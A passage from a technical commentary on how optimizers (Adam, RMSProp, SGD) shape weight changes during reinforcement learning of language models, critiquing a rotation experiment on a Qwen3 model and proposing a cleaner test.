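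Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that adaptive step sizes matter less in reinforcement learning because Adam's divisors vary less there. The divisors' standard deviation was 22 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. But making all gradients 22 times smaller would lower it just as much while hardly changing Adam's steps. RMSProp's dense changes also show that the divisors had a large effect on the weights, though little effect on the scores.

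These runs show that very different changes to the weights can lead to similar scores. As with outlier activations, replacing Adam with SGD can't show whether the native axes matter. Testing that would require running Adam along rotated axes. The experiments also didn't measure forgetting, so it's unclear whether SGD's poor frontier in supervised fine-tuning carries over to reinforcement learning.

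### Rotating a model before training it

Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing the role of the coordinate axes in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They rotated the value and output matrices of two layers together, which leaves the model's function unchanged, and also reordered the attention heads in one of these layers. After reinforcement learning, the positions of the changed weights in these two layers overlapped with those from an unmodified run no more than expected by chance. The overlap stayed high in all the other layers.

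They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the changes go. The result fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show that Adam learned something different. Reordering the heads moves their weights to other positions, and Adam's updates move with them. A position-by-position comparison then shows little overlap even if both models have learned the same function. Rotation causes a similar problem with any optimizer, because a change to one weight in the old axes becomes small changes to many weights in the new ones.

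Rounding complicates the test further. It acts on each stored number separately, so training in bfloat16 can depend on the axes even with SGD.

A cleaner test would train the original and the rotated model with both AdamW and SGD, keep all weights in full precision, and rotate the rotated model's weight changes back before comparing them with the original's. With SGD, the changes should agree up to rounding errors. If they differ under AdamW, the native axes affect what reinforcement learning changes in the model. The runs would have to use the same generated answers, at least for the first few updates, because a tiny numerical difference can change a model's answer, and therefore the data it trains on.
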